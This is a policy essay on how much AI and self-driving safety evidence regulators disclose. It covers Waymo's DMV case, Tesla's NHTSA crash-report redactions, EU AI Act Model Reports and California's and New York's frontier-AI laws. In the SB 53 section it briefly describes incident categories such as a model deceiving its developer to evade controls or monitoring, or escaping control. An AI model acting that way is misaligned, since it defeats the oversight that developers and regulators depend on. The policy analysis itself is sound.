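Unlike most AI developers, companies that run self-driving cars commercially in California need a state permit, and they must explain how the cars work to get one. They must also report crashes to the federal government. Waymo went to court to keep parts of its permit application secret, and Tesla did the same for parts of its crash reports. Both companies wanted to protect commercial secrets from competitors, not to keep information from attackers.

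### Waymo's permit application

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, applied to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in early 2021 for a permit to deploy its cars on public streets. The application described what the cars were designed to do and how the company operated them. The DMV asked follow-up questions, and Waymo marked both the application and its answers as confidential.

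That October, someone requested the file under the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. According to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the DMV asked Waymo for a redacted version, and the requester challenged some of the redactions. Waymo withdrew a few of them on 20 January 2022 and kept the rest. The DMV then said it would have to release the unredacted file unless a court ordered otherwise. The department doesn't seem to have decided for itself which passages were secret.

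CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022) lists the subjects Waymo sued to protect: how the emergency backup system works, how the company assesses collisions and fixes what led to them, and how the cars handle certain driving conditions. The file also covered how the cars interact with Waymo's support staff. Rivals could probably learn something from all of this, but outsiders would need the same passages to judge whether the DMV should have let the cars onto the road. Also, a rival that copied Waymo's method of learning from collisions would mostly end up with safer cars.

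Waymo also predicted "a chilling effect across the industry", saying companies would not invest in self-driving cars in California if the state released their trade secrets (Los Angeles Times, 2022).

The judge temporarily barred release on 31 January. Two weeks later the DMV filed notice that it did not oppose a longer ban, and on 22 February the judge granted a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. The requester never took part. The Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) described this as a key factor in the outcome.

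California law left room for an argument about the public interest. The owner of a trade secret may refuse to disclose it only if secrecy will not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice", a condition missing from Exemption 4, the federal exemption for business information. A requester could have argued that it is unjust to keep people who share the road with a company's cars from knowing how it responds to collisions. Nobody did, so the judge found no evidence of injustice and rated Waymo's chance of winning as "very high". The judge also saw no harm in delay, since nobody had claimed to need the records urgently. By contrast, when drug companies sued the European Medicines Agency over its decisions to release their trial reports, the agency defended those decisions, in PTC's case for about four years.

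Press criticism focused on the precedent. Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* reported that the court had let Waymo hide some of its safety data and that other self-driving companies might benefit. A summary on Slashdot raised the possibility of broader trade-secret protection for information about public safety. The law firm O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) presented the case as a model for other companies. The ruling is a weak precedent, because a trial judge's provisional order in an unopposed case binds no other court. The greater worry for requesters is that they have to hire a lawyer or lose when an agency won't defend disclosure.

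The disputed passages covered Waymo's procedures for dealing with collisions. The DMV separately posts the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file, so the headlines about secret "crash data" were somewhat misleading.

### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, began requiring crash reports in June 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which can steer and control speed at the same time but need a driver who pays attention throughout.

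NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company must report such a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it must also report less serious crashes every month, generally those that cause more than $1,000 of damage. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

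NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, and it settled most questions of confidentiality in advance. Citing *Argus Leader*, it told companies that it would publish nearly all of the form and was giving them no assurance of secrecy. It allows them to claim confidentiality for only three fields:

- the name of the software version that was driving or assisting
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions its maker designed the system for, such as certain kinds of road, speed or weather
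- the narrative, a written account of what happened

A company has to justify each confidentiality claim to NHTSA's chief counsel, who can reject it. NHTSA has asked companies to keep their claims narrow. According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*, the public files replace withheld text with a label stating that the field "may contain" confidential business information. The label therefore doesn't show whether NHTSA agreed that the text was confidential.

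### What readers cannot work out from Tesla's reports

Most of the driver-assistance crashes in the files involve Teslas, and the electric-vehicle news site Electrek accuses Tesla of abusing the confidentiality rules to have most of the data redacted. Waymo, which fought hard over its permit file, has generally left its crash narratives readable. Anyone can read how a Waymo car was hit from behind at a junction, but a comparable Tesla report may show little more than the date, the damage and the injuries.

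Without the version name, outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars safer, but NHTSA can ask Tesla directly. In an investigation of how Full Self-Driving copes when its cameras can't see properly, NHTSA learned from Tesla's analysis that a software update might have affected three of nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions in which the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In the same investigation, Tesla sought secrecy for marked parts of its answers about 22 reported crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and 8 more (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

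The design-domain field records whether the system was designed for the road and weather conditions in which the crash happened. If it was, the crash may point to a flaw in the system. If it wasn't, the question is why the driver was able to use it in those conditions. An outsider might still guess the answer from a map, but NHTSA has also withheld the exact locations of crashes to protect people's privacy.

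The narrative is often the only place to learn how the crash unfolded and who hit whom. When asked which kind of system was on, companies can answer "Unknown, see Narrative". NHTSA leaves such reports out of its charts. If the company has also withheld the narrative, readers can't tell from the report which kind of system was on.

AI incident reports could have much the same three fields: the model's version, whether someone was using it as the developer intended, and an account of what went wrong. The account might describe a working attack, which would be a good reason to withhold part of it, but the other two fields would rarely help an attacker much. For now, state AI laws give the public less information than NHTSA's redacted spreadsheets do, because California and New York keep the incident reports themselves confidential.

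### Tesla's reply and the Washington Post's suit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act in May 2024, and Law360 (2024) lists the case as assigned to Judge Tanya Chutkan in Washington. Tesla joined the case to argue for secrecy. In a June 2025 filing, it said that rivals could use the data to assess each version of its hardware and software, which would normally cost them a lot of money, and to work out how many crashes involved each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

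Tesla also argued that disclosure could harm its reputation, because reports may reflect only a preliminary investigation and competitors could draw "speculative conclusions" from them to advertise their own technology at Tesla's expense. NHTSA agreed. Hurd (2025), in *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*, takes this to mean that Tesla was afraid of putting off buyers, and asks whether NHTSA exists to protect a company or the people on the road.

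Tesla is right that the data are easy to misread. The reports don't include how many miles each system has driven, so no one can calculate a crash rate from them alone, and NHTSA warns that they may be incomplete or unverified. Companies also differ in how they learn about crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* says that Ford's monitoring programs were not designed to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia from federal investigators a month later. A maker that collects more data from its cars will report more crashes, even if the cars are no more dangerous. Tesla executives have complained that the reporting rule makes their record look worse than it is, according to MPR News (2025).

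But this is a poor argument for withholding the three fields. The most misleading comparison, each maker's total number of crashes, is already public. The narratives would help Tesla when another driver was at fault, and publishing the miles driven would answer most of the complaint. Tesla's reporting has also been unreliable. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an inquiry into numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

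### The ruling of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, the judge ruled partly for each side. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), NHTSA may withhold Tesla's version names and narratives under Exemption 4. The Post had argued that Tesla drivers can already see individual data points on their phones or on the car's screen, but the judge said this did not make the collected data public.

The judge found that NHTSA had not justified withholding the design-domain field, perhaps the most useful yes-or-no answer on the form. Tesla does treat the field as confidential, but the 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act also requires that publication would foreseeably cause harm, and the judge could not tell whether it would harm Tesla's business. Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) confirms that NHTSA lost on this field for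 that reason. This is one of the few cases in which the harm test has made a difference in a dispute over safety evidence.

The judge put off a decision on crash locations. The privacy interest looked very small, because a location alone doesn't identify anyone, but NHTSA could provide more information about that interest.

NHTSA had also withheld other manufacturers' data, relying on their requests for confidentiality and its own earlier decisions to grant them. The judge found this insufficient because confidentiality depends on how each company customarily treats its own information. Tesla had filed evidence of its practice, but the agency had not properly filed such evidence for the others. One manufacturer's crash narrative can therefore be public while another's account of a nearly identical crash is secret, and the rule favours whichever company has been most consistently secretive.

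NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's earlier confidentiality requests, with few exceptions, and the judge held that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this. That also counted in Tesla's favour. A regulator that approves secrecy claims without much scrutiny therefore makes later claims harder to refuse.

Other requesters have been less successful than the Post. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the same court let NHTSA withhold different Tesla records. The requester relied mainly on a regulation that normally gives NHTSA 20 working days to rule on a confidentiality claim once someone asks for the information, and did not show that Tesla's material was already officially public.

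### The 2025 amendment and the planned rule

The order nearly ended before the Post's case was decided. Tesla had lobbied the Trump administration to drop the reporting requirement, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, was then close to the president. The reports had already helped NHTSA build its case for a recall of Autopilot. Missy Cummings, who studied them as an adviser at the agency, told MPR News that she "saw crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas".

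The Transportation Department kept the order but narrowed it, effective June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a car was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* objected to the loss of reports and said the department had done little about crashes that companies never report. The three confidential fields did not change.

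In May 2026 NHTSA requested approval, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, to keep collecting crash reports for another three years. Consumer Reports supported this but criticised the redactions. It accepted that some technical details might deserve protection, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". It also wanted NHTSA to require reports from any company that is technically able to receive the data from its cars, so that a company could not avoid reporting by choosing not to look at the data.

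NHTSA could make both changes in a formal rule. The law firm Sidley notes that the agency's 2026 agenda still includes a proposal to turn most of the order into a regulation. A regulation would make the reporting duty harder for a later administration to drop. NHTSA would have to take public comments before adopting it, including on whether a company should still be able to redact its account of a crash.

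## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the public much less safety information than the American road-safety regulator, which publishes nearly all of each crash report and lets carmakers claim confidentiality for three fields. Developers of the most capable models generally send the European Commission a long safety report on each model, but the only document the Act requires every developer to publish is a summary of the model's training data. Journalists can request the safety reports under the EU's access-to-documents regulation, but no EU court seems to have ruled on how the Commission must respond.

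### Evidence that reaches the authorities

The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. It could not demand information or access to a model until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so for a year it depended on what companies were willing to send.

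Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. It requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). They must also give some documentation to companies that build products on the model. Developers who release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the content used for training.

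*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for this documentation. An official who asks for part of it must state the legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for items strictly necessary at the time. The form also specifies who can see each item. For example, the AI Office can see a model's exact parameter count, while national authorities and companies building on the model get only a range. The form recommends 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on its training, so a rival who obtained a completed form would probably learn little.

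Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

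The safety report comes from the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

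That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, commits a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law obliges it to. The report must contain, among other things:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that judgement wrong
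- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
- the safeguards and their limits, and the measures that protect the model from theft
- the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months
- discoveries that change the wider risk, such as a new way of making models more capable

The last two items make a Model Report more commercially sensitive than a drug trial report. Plans for future studies are among the few things that EMA lets drug companies redact, and a Model Report has a separate heading for such plans.

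For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents within a set time of learning that its model was involved, which is two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The final incident report must explain the cause, including the inputs that led to the harm and any way around the safeguards, so some of these reports will describe a successful attack.

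### Evidence that reaches the public

| Evidence | What the authorities get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Strictly necessary items, on request | Nothing required |
| Summary of training content | The published summary | The full summary |
| Safety framework (the company's general method for managing risk) | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | A summary, where necessary |
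| Model Report | Unredacted, normally by release | A summary, where necessary |
| Serious incident reports | First report in 2 to 15 days | Nothing required |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) commits signatories to publish a summary of a framework or Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories can remove passages to protect their safeguards, security or sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. The Code does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, so in practice the developer decides first. Outsiders who disagree have to argue about a risk without having seen what the developer wrote about it.

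The Digital Services Act, under which X had to publish its risk report, is stricter than the Code. A platform must publish the report itself and give the Commission a statement of reasons for whatever it redacts. The Code does not require such a statement. The AI Office has the unredacted Model Report, so its staff could compare it with the public summary, much as FDA staff compared rejection letters with press releases in 2015, but the Code does not oblige them to.

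Some AI products may come under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, covers chatbots and other AI systems that qualify as very large online platforms or search engines, a category that requires 45 million monthly users in the EU. For these systems, the authorities are to start from the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires. A developer could therefore have to publish a risk report on its chatbot while the report on the model inside it stays with the AI Office. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

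The amendments also require the AI Office to publish its decisions against AI systems it supervises directly, mainly those a developer builds on its own model. The published version must give the parties' names, the main content and any penalty. The rules for proceedings about the models themselves contain no such duty, but they let the Commission ask companies to mark the business secrets in a decision, which suggests the Commission expects to publish some of these decisions.

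### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Article 78 binds the Commission, the national authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, and everyone else involved in applying the Act. Its first paragraph tells them to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, "in accordance with Union or national law", so as to protect five interests:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
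- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The Act lists commercial secrecy and security as separate grounds for confidentiality, so an official who wants to withhold a working jailbreak doesn't have to claim that it is a business secret.

Only the commercial entry has an exception, for the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, in which a court must reject a company's claim against someone who acquired, used or disclosed its secret. These cases include journalism and other exercises of free expression, exposure of misconduct in the public interest, disclosure by workers to their representatives, and protection of another legally recognised interest. The directive was written for lawsuits between a company and whoever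 revealed its secret, so it is unclear how the exception applies to an authority that holds the secret lawfully. It seems more likely to protect a journalist or whistleblower than to allow the AI Office to publish.

Under the second paragraph, the authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete them once they are no longer needed. Deletion is a sensible protection against theft, but it also means that the public can no longer request the documents from the Commission. Signatories of the Code must keep their own documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, but access law doesn't apply to signatories.

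Article 78(3) mostly concerns police, border and asylum authorities. If regulators have exchanged information in confidence about a high-risk system that one of these bodies uses, and disclosing it would endanger security, they must first consult the regulator that supplied it and the body using the system. If one of these bodies built the system itself, the technical documentation must stay on its premises.

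Under the fourth paragraph, confidentiality does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The AI Office could therefore warn people about a dangerous model without publishing the evidence. The fifth paragraph allows authorities to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under certain conditions.

The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 78. The recital explaining it, reproduced in DATUREX GmbH's *Recital 167* (2024), gives the purpose of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities. It does not mention keeping developers willing to cooperate, the reason the Commission usually gives.

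### Employee-level access and secret tests

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for testing models and fining their developers. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

When the Commission decides to test a model, it can demand access to the model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. It can also demand the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. This access can include every level that the developer gives its own employees. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the tests.

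The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise read them in its logs and train the model to pass them. But the developer also loses a record it might need to investigate a leak of its weights, which may be why the regulation limits the power to what is necessary.

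The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must first consider their information security and any contracts they have had with the developer, or with another one, over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential and follow Article 78's rules on collecting and deleting data, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who doesn't protect secrets adequately. The regulation gives them no right to publish their findings. By contrast, a developer that has signed the Code must include available reports from the evaluators it hires in its Model Report, in a way that leaves those evaluators in control of publishing their own findings.

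### Who sees the file in a case

If the Commission sends a developer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the developer may see the evidence against it. Some of that evidence may belong to others, such as a rival or a company that built a product on the model and complained. Commission rules therefore create two levels of access. The developer gets every document mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer must name to the Commission in advance, can normally read the whole file without redactions, except for the authorities' internal documents and confidential correspondence. They may have to read it at the Commission's offices. They can't tell their client what they read and can use it only for that case or related proceedings. If one of them goes to work for the developer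 or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the Commission must be told, and that person must confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

Giving two groups of people different rights may sound cumbersome, but unlike redaction, it lets someone on the developer's side read the evidence the developer has to defend itself against.

Article 9 governs secrecy claims in these proceedings. The Commission can set a deadline for the supplier of a document to justify each claim, provide a non-confidential version and briefly describe the redacted information. If the supplier doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also overrule a claim because the information isn't secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must then give the supplier a week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission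 must adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

This timetable would have given companies two weeks to ask the General Court for an emergency order, as AbbVie did in its case against the EMA. That would have been enough only if a company already had its evidence ready. The American pesticide law gives companies 30 days.

Article 9 covers only documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. On a plain reading, it does not cover a Model Report that a company submits routinely. So the Commission can make a developer justify its redactions only after deciding that the developer may have broken the law.

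### A journalist's request for a Model Report

According to Privacy International, the Commission's 2024 rules allow only EU citizens, EU residents and organisations registered in the EU to request documents such as the Model Report on a newly released model. No decision on a request for a Model Report seems to be public yet, but people have begun to use access law to request information from the AI Office. Carvalho, for instance, asked it which civil-society groups had taken part in drafting the Code.

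The closest precedent is X's risk report, which Alexander Fanta of the news outlet Follow the Money requested in *X's DSA risk assessment*. The Commission refused on a general presumption of confidentiality, and it would probably like to refuse a Model Report in the same way. Privacy International's account of the files that the 2024 rules presume confidential doesn't mention the AI Act. This may not matter much, because the account also quotes internal guidance under which staff refuse access without individual assessment in several kinds of inquiry where the courts have "not (yet)" recognised a presumption.

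The Commission would have a reasonable legal argument. Courts accepted the presumption for merger and State aid files because outsiders could otherwise use access requests to get round the rules that close those files to them. The AI Act now has much the same kind of rules, since Article 78 imposes confidentiality and the 2026 regulation opens the file only to the accused developer and its named advisers.

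The Commission's position is also stronger than it was in the X case. The European Ombudsman relied mainly on X's legal duties to publish its report and to supply it, and developers have neither duty for Model Reports. Model Reports are part of a voluntary code, and a company that feared disclosure could withdraw from the code. It would still have to satisfy Article 55, but might do so with a less informative document.

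However, the cases that created the presumption were about investigations, while a Model Report is a routine filing submitted before anyone suspects a breach. In that respect it resembles the reports in the PTC and MSD cases, where the courts refused to impose a presumption and upheld EMA's passage-by-passage review.

Article 78 doesn't settle the matter either. It requires confidentiality in accordance with EU law, and the access regulation is EU law. The European Ombudsman said that neither the Digital Services Act nor the access regulation takes priority over the other, and the same reasoning applies to the AI Act. The preamble to the Trade Secrets Directive also preserves the rules under which EU institutions disclose business information.

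The Code lets a developer deliver its Model Report to the AI Office "through a publicly accessible link". This may be the best argument for judging confidentiality passage by passage, since it is hard to maintain that such reports are confidential by nature if a company can comply by posting the whole report online.

The AI Act has no blanket secrecy clause for Model Reports, unlike EU rules adopted in 2024 that classify the environmental performance data of individual data centres as confidential. Microsoft and a technology lobby group had proposed nearly the same wording for the data-centre clause, according to an investigation that Privacy International describes, and legal experts doubted that the clause was compatible with EU transparency law.

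The stronger argument therefore favors passage-by-passage review for a report that the AI Office only holds. The Commission could withhold security measures and dangerous test samples on public-security grounds, and probably the six-month plans as commercial information. But the journalist should get much of what the report says about why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to release the model, and which outside evaluators it used, along with a good share of the test results. To argue that the public interest overrides commercial harm, she could cite the European Ombudsman's final decision on X, which found a "growing and important public interest" in timely information about the risks of large platforms, partly because AI tools are developing so fast.

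Once the Commission opens proceedings against the developer, a court is much more likely to uphold a presumption of confidentiality, because there is then an investigation to protect and detailed rules on who may see the file. The Commission might also argue that the report was in a case file from the start. In X's case it argued that risk reports join the platform's case file on receipt and should stay confidential before, during and after an investigation. The European Ombudsman objected that successive reports cover similar ground, so an investigation into a few issues could keep whole reports closed for years. Model Reports, which are updated every six months, would have the same problem.

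A journalist might win and still get the report too late to use it. Fanta's case took more than two and a half years and ended without the Commission releasing anything itself. A signatory might have updated its Model Report five times in that period. De Capitani and others, and the environmental group ClientEarth, have challenged the 2024 rules in the General Court. Both cases were still pending when the Ombudsman made her recommendation in November 2025. The court has held that internal rules of this kind must comply with the access regulation. If it annuls the 2024 rules, the Commission will lose its list but can still make its argument from the merger and State aid cases.

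The AI Office could avoid much of this dispute by asking for a non-confidential version with every Model Report, as the European Food Safety Authority does with pesticide studies. Signatories already have to decide what to remove when they write a public summary, and the Office could check their choices against the full text before anyone made a request.

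## California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents on their own websites but gives the state no stated right to a fuller version. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the regulator receives a developer's full safety report and the public gets a summary at most. California also receives short confidential reports about serious incidents and about risks inside the company. These reports are exempt from public records requests. New York adopted most of California's design in 2026.

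### The documents developers must publish

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

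A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing something like a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

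A developer must issue a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. Larger developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

A developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether a redaction was meant to protect against competitors or attackers.

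### Redactions that no official reviews

The European Medicines Agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency can reject a company's secrecy claims because they have the full document. Under California's SB 53, the developer decides what to redact, and no official reviews the decision. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each document that breaks the law's rules. That presumably includes documents with unnecessary redactions, but the Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect them. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have given the Attorney General redacted records and the right to request unredacted ones, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

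SB 53 doesn't require any agency to count redactions either, so there is no official figure for 2026 to compare with the European agency's 21 pages. A count would probably mislead anyway, because the act requires summaries, and a developer can leave something out of a summary without redacting it or explaining the omission. Most companies would choose a shorter summary over a redaction they had to justify.

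An earlier version of the bill would have made this harder by requiring developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The final text requires only a description of how a developer "approaches" each subject. Visible redactions are more likely in companies' voluntary risk reports, which can go into more detail than the act requires.

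### The reports that go to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries matter because a company may use a model internally well before releasing it, and the transparency report is due only on release.

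Developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in harm
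- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only once someone has been hurt as a result.

The incident form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use. Incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from employees who raise concerns are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exemption's wording seems broad enough to cover incident reports from members of the public, who use the same reporting system. The office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first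 "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

From January 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and send it to the legislature and the governor. The act doesn't mention publication, but the report is not on the list of exempt documents, so people can probably request it. It may not contain much, because few companies train such large models and describing an incident in any detail could identify the company involved.

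If a model deceived the people monitoring it inside a company, the state would receive a report within about two weeks. Unless the company or the state chose to release more, the public would see the incident only as part of an anonymous yearly total.

### How legislators justified the exemption

California's constitution requires lawmakers to state a reason whenever they limit access to official records. The reason given in SB 53 is that the reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Protecting trade secrets is not part of the stated reason.

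That is a good reason to withhold some passages but a weak one for exempting every report in full and permanently, because an incident's date, or a plain account of it two years later, would rarely help an attacker. The exemption is automatic. The act has no harm test or public interest test for these reports, so officials never have to consider whether disclosing a particular one would be dangerous.

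The legislative record suggests that California made some safety evidence confidential to reduce opposition to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes that the bill's author had made "to address opposition concerns". One replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries. Another removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

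The same analysis defends the transparency reports by citing the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, a comparison that comes from the expert group Newsom set up after the veto. But the closest thing in AI to a tobacco company's in-house research is probably a company's assessment of the models it uses internally, and legislators had just closed those assessments to the public.

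Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wanted still less disclosure. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the state, which could make people less safe. That is a serious objection to any central store of safety evidence, but a thief would learn less from summaries than from full assessments. The groups also argued that it would be better not to require sensitive information at all than to make developers justify redacting it. Without redactions, however, readers would lose the only sign that something was missing. Anthropic supported the bill and said that it would formalise what it and many competitors already did.

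### New York's RAISE Act

New York began with a stricter bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the State Senate first received it in 2025, would have let the Attorney General read a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 gave two state bodies access to unredacted protocols and required an annual independent audit with a published summary.

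Hochul signed the bill only after the legislature had agreed to change it. The amending act (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the original text with one modelled on California's and dropped the audits and the right to unredacted protocols. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Public; the developer redacts and explains | Same |
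| Unredacted versions | Developer keeps them for five years | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Public requests for these reports | Exempt | Exempt |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

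New York's confidentiality is slightly wider than California's, because an incident report stays exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law after officials pass it to another government body. A state can't bind federal agencies, so the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply to any copy they hold.

The amending act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts assessments of internal-use risk submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The equivalent cross-reference in California's act is correct. A requester could argue that New York's summaries of these assessments are therefore not exempt. The argument would probably fail, since the act elsewhere requires a confidential way of submitting the summaries, but it would be worth raising in a lawyer's letter.

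New York's greater advantage is that it can tighten its rules without a new statute. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California gave its agency no such broad power. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can consider requiring further reports or publications, including copies of the frameworks. The governor has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will help the office review the frameworks companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the office asked for unredacted copies, officials could compare what a developer wrote with what it published.

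Senate Bill 10373, introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026), would require each large developer to hire an independent verifier every year. The verifier would read the unredacted documents, check whether each redaction met the legal test and publish a summary. The state could inspect the full report, but it would be exempt from public records requests. Developers would choose their own verifiers until 2029, when the state would start to require accreditation. The bill would supply the missing check on redactions without requiring the state to store the secrets. Illinois has already passed a law that provides for independent audits, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

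### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

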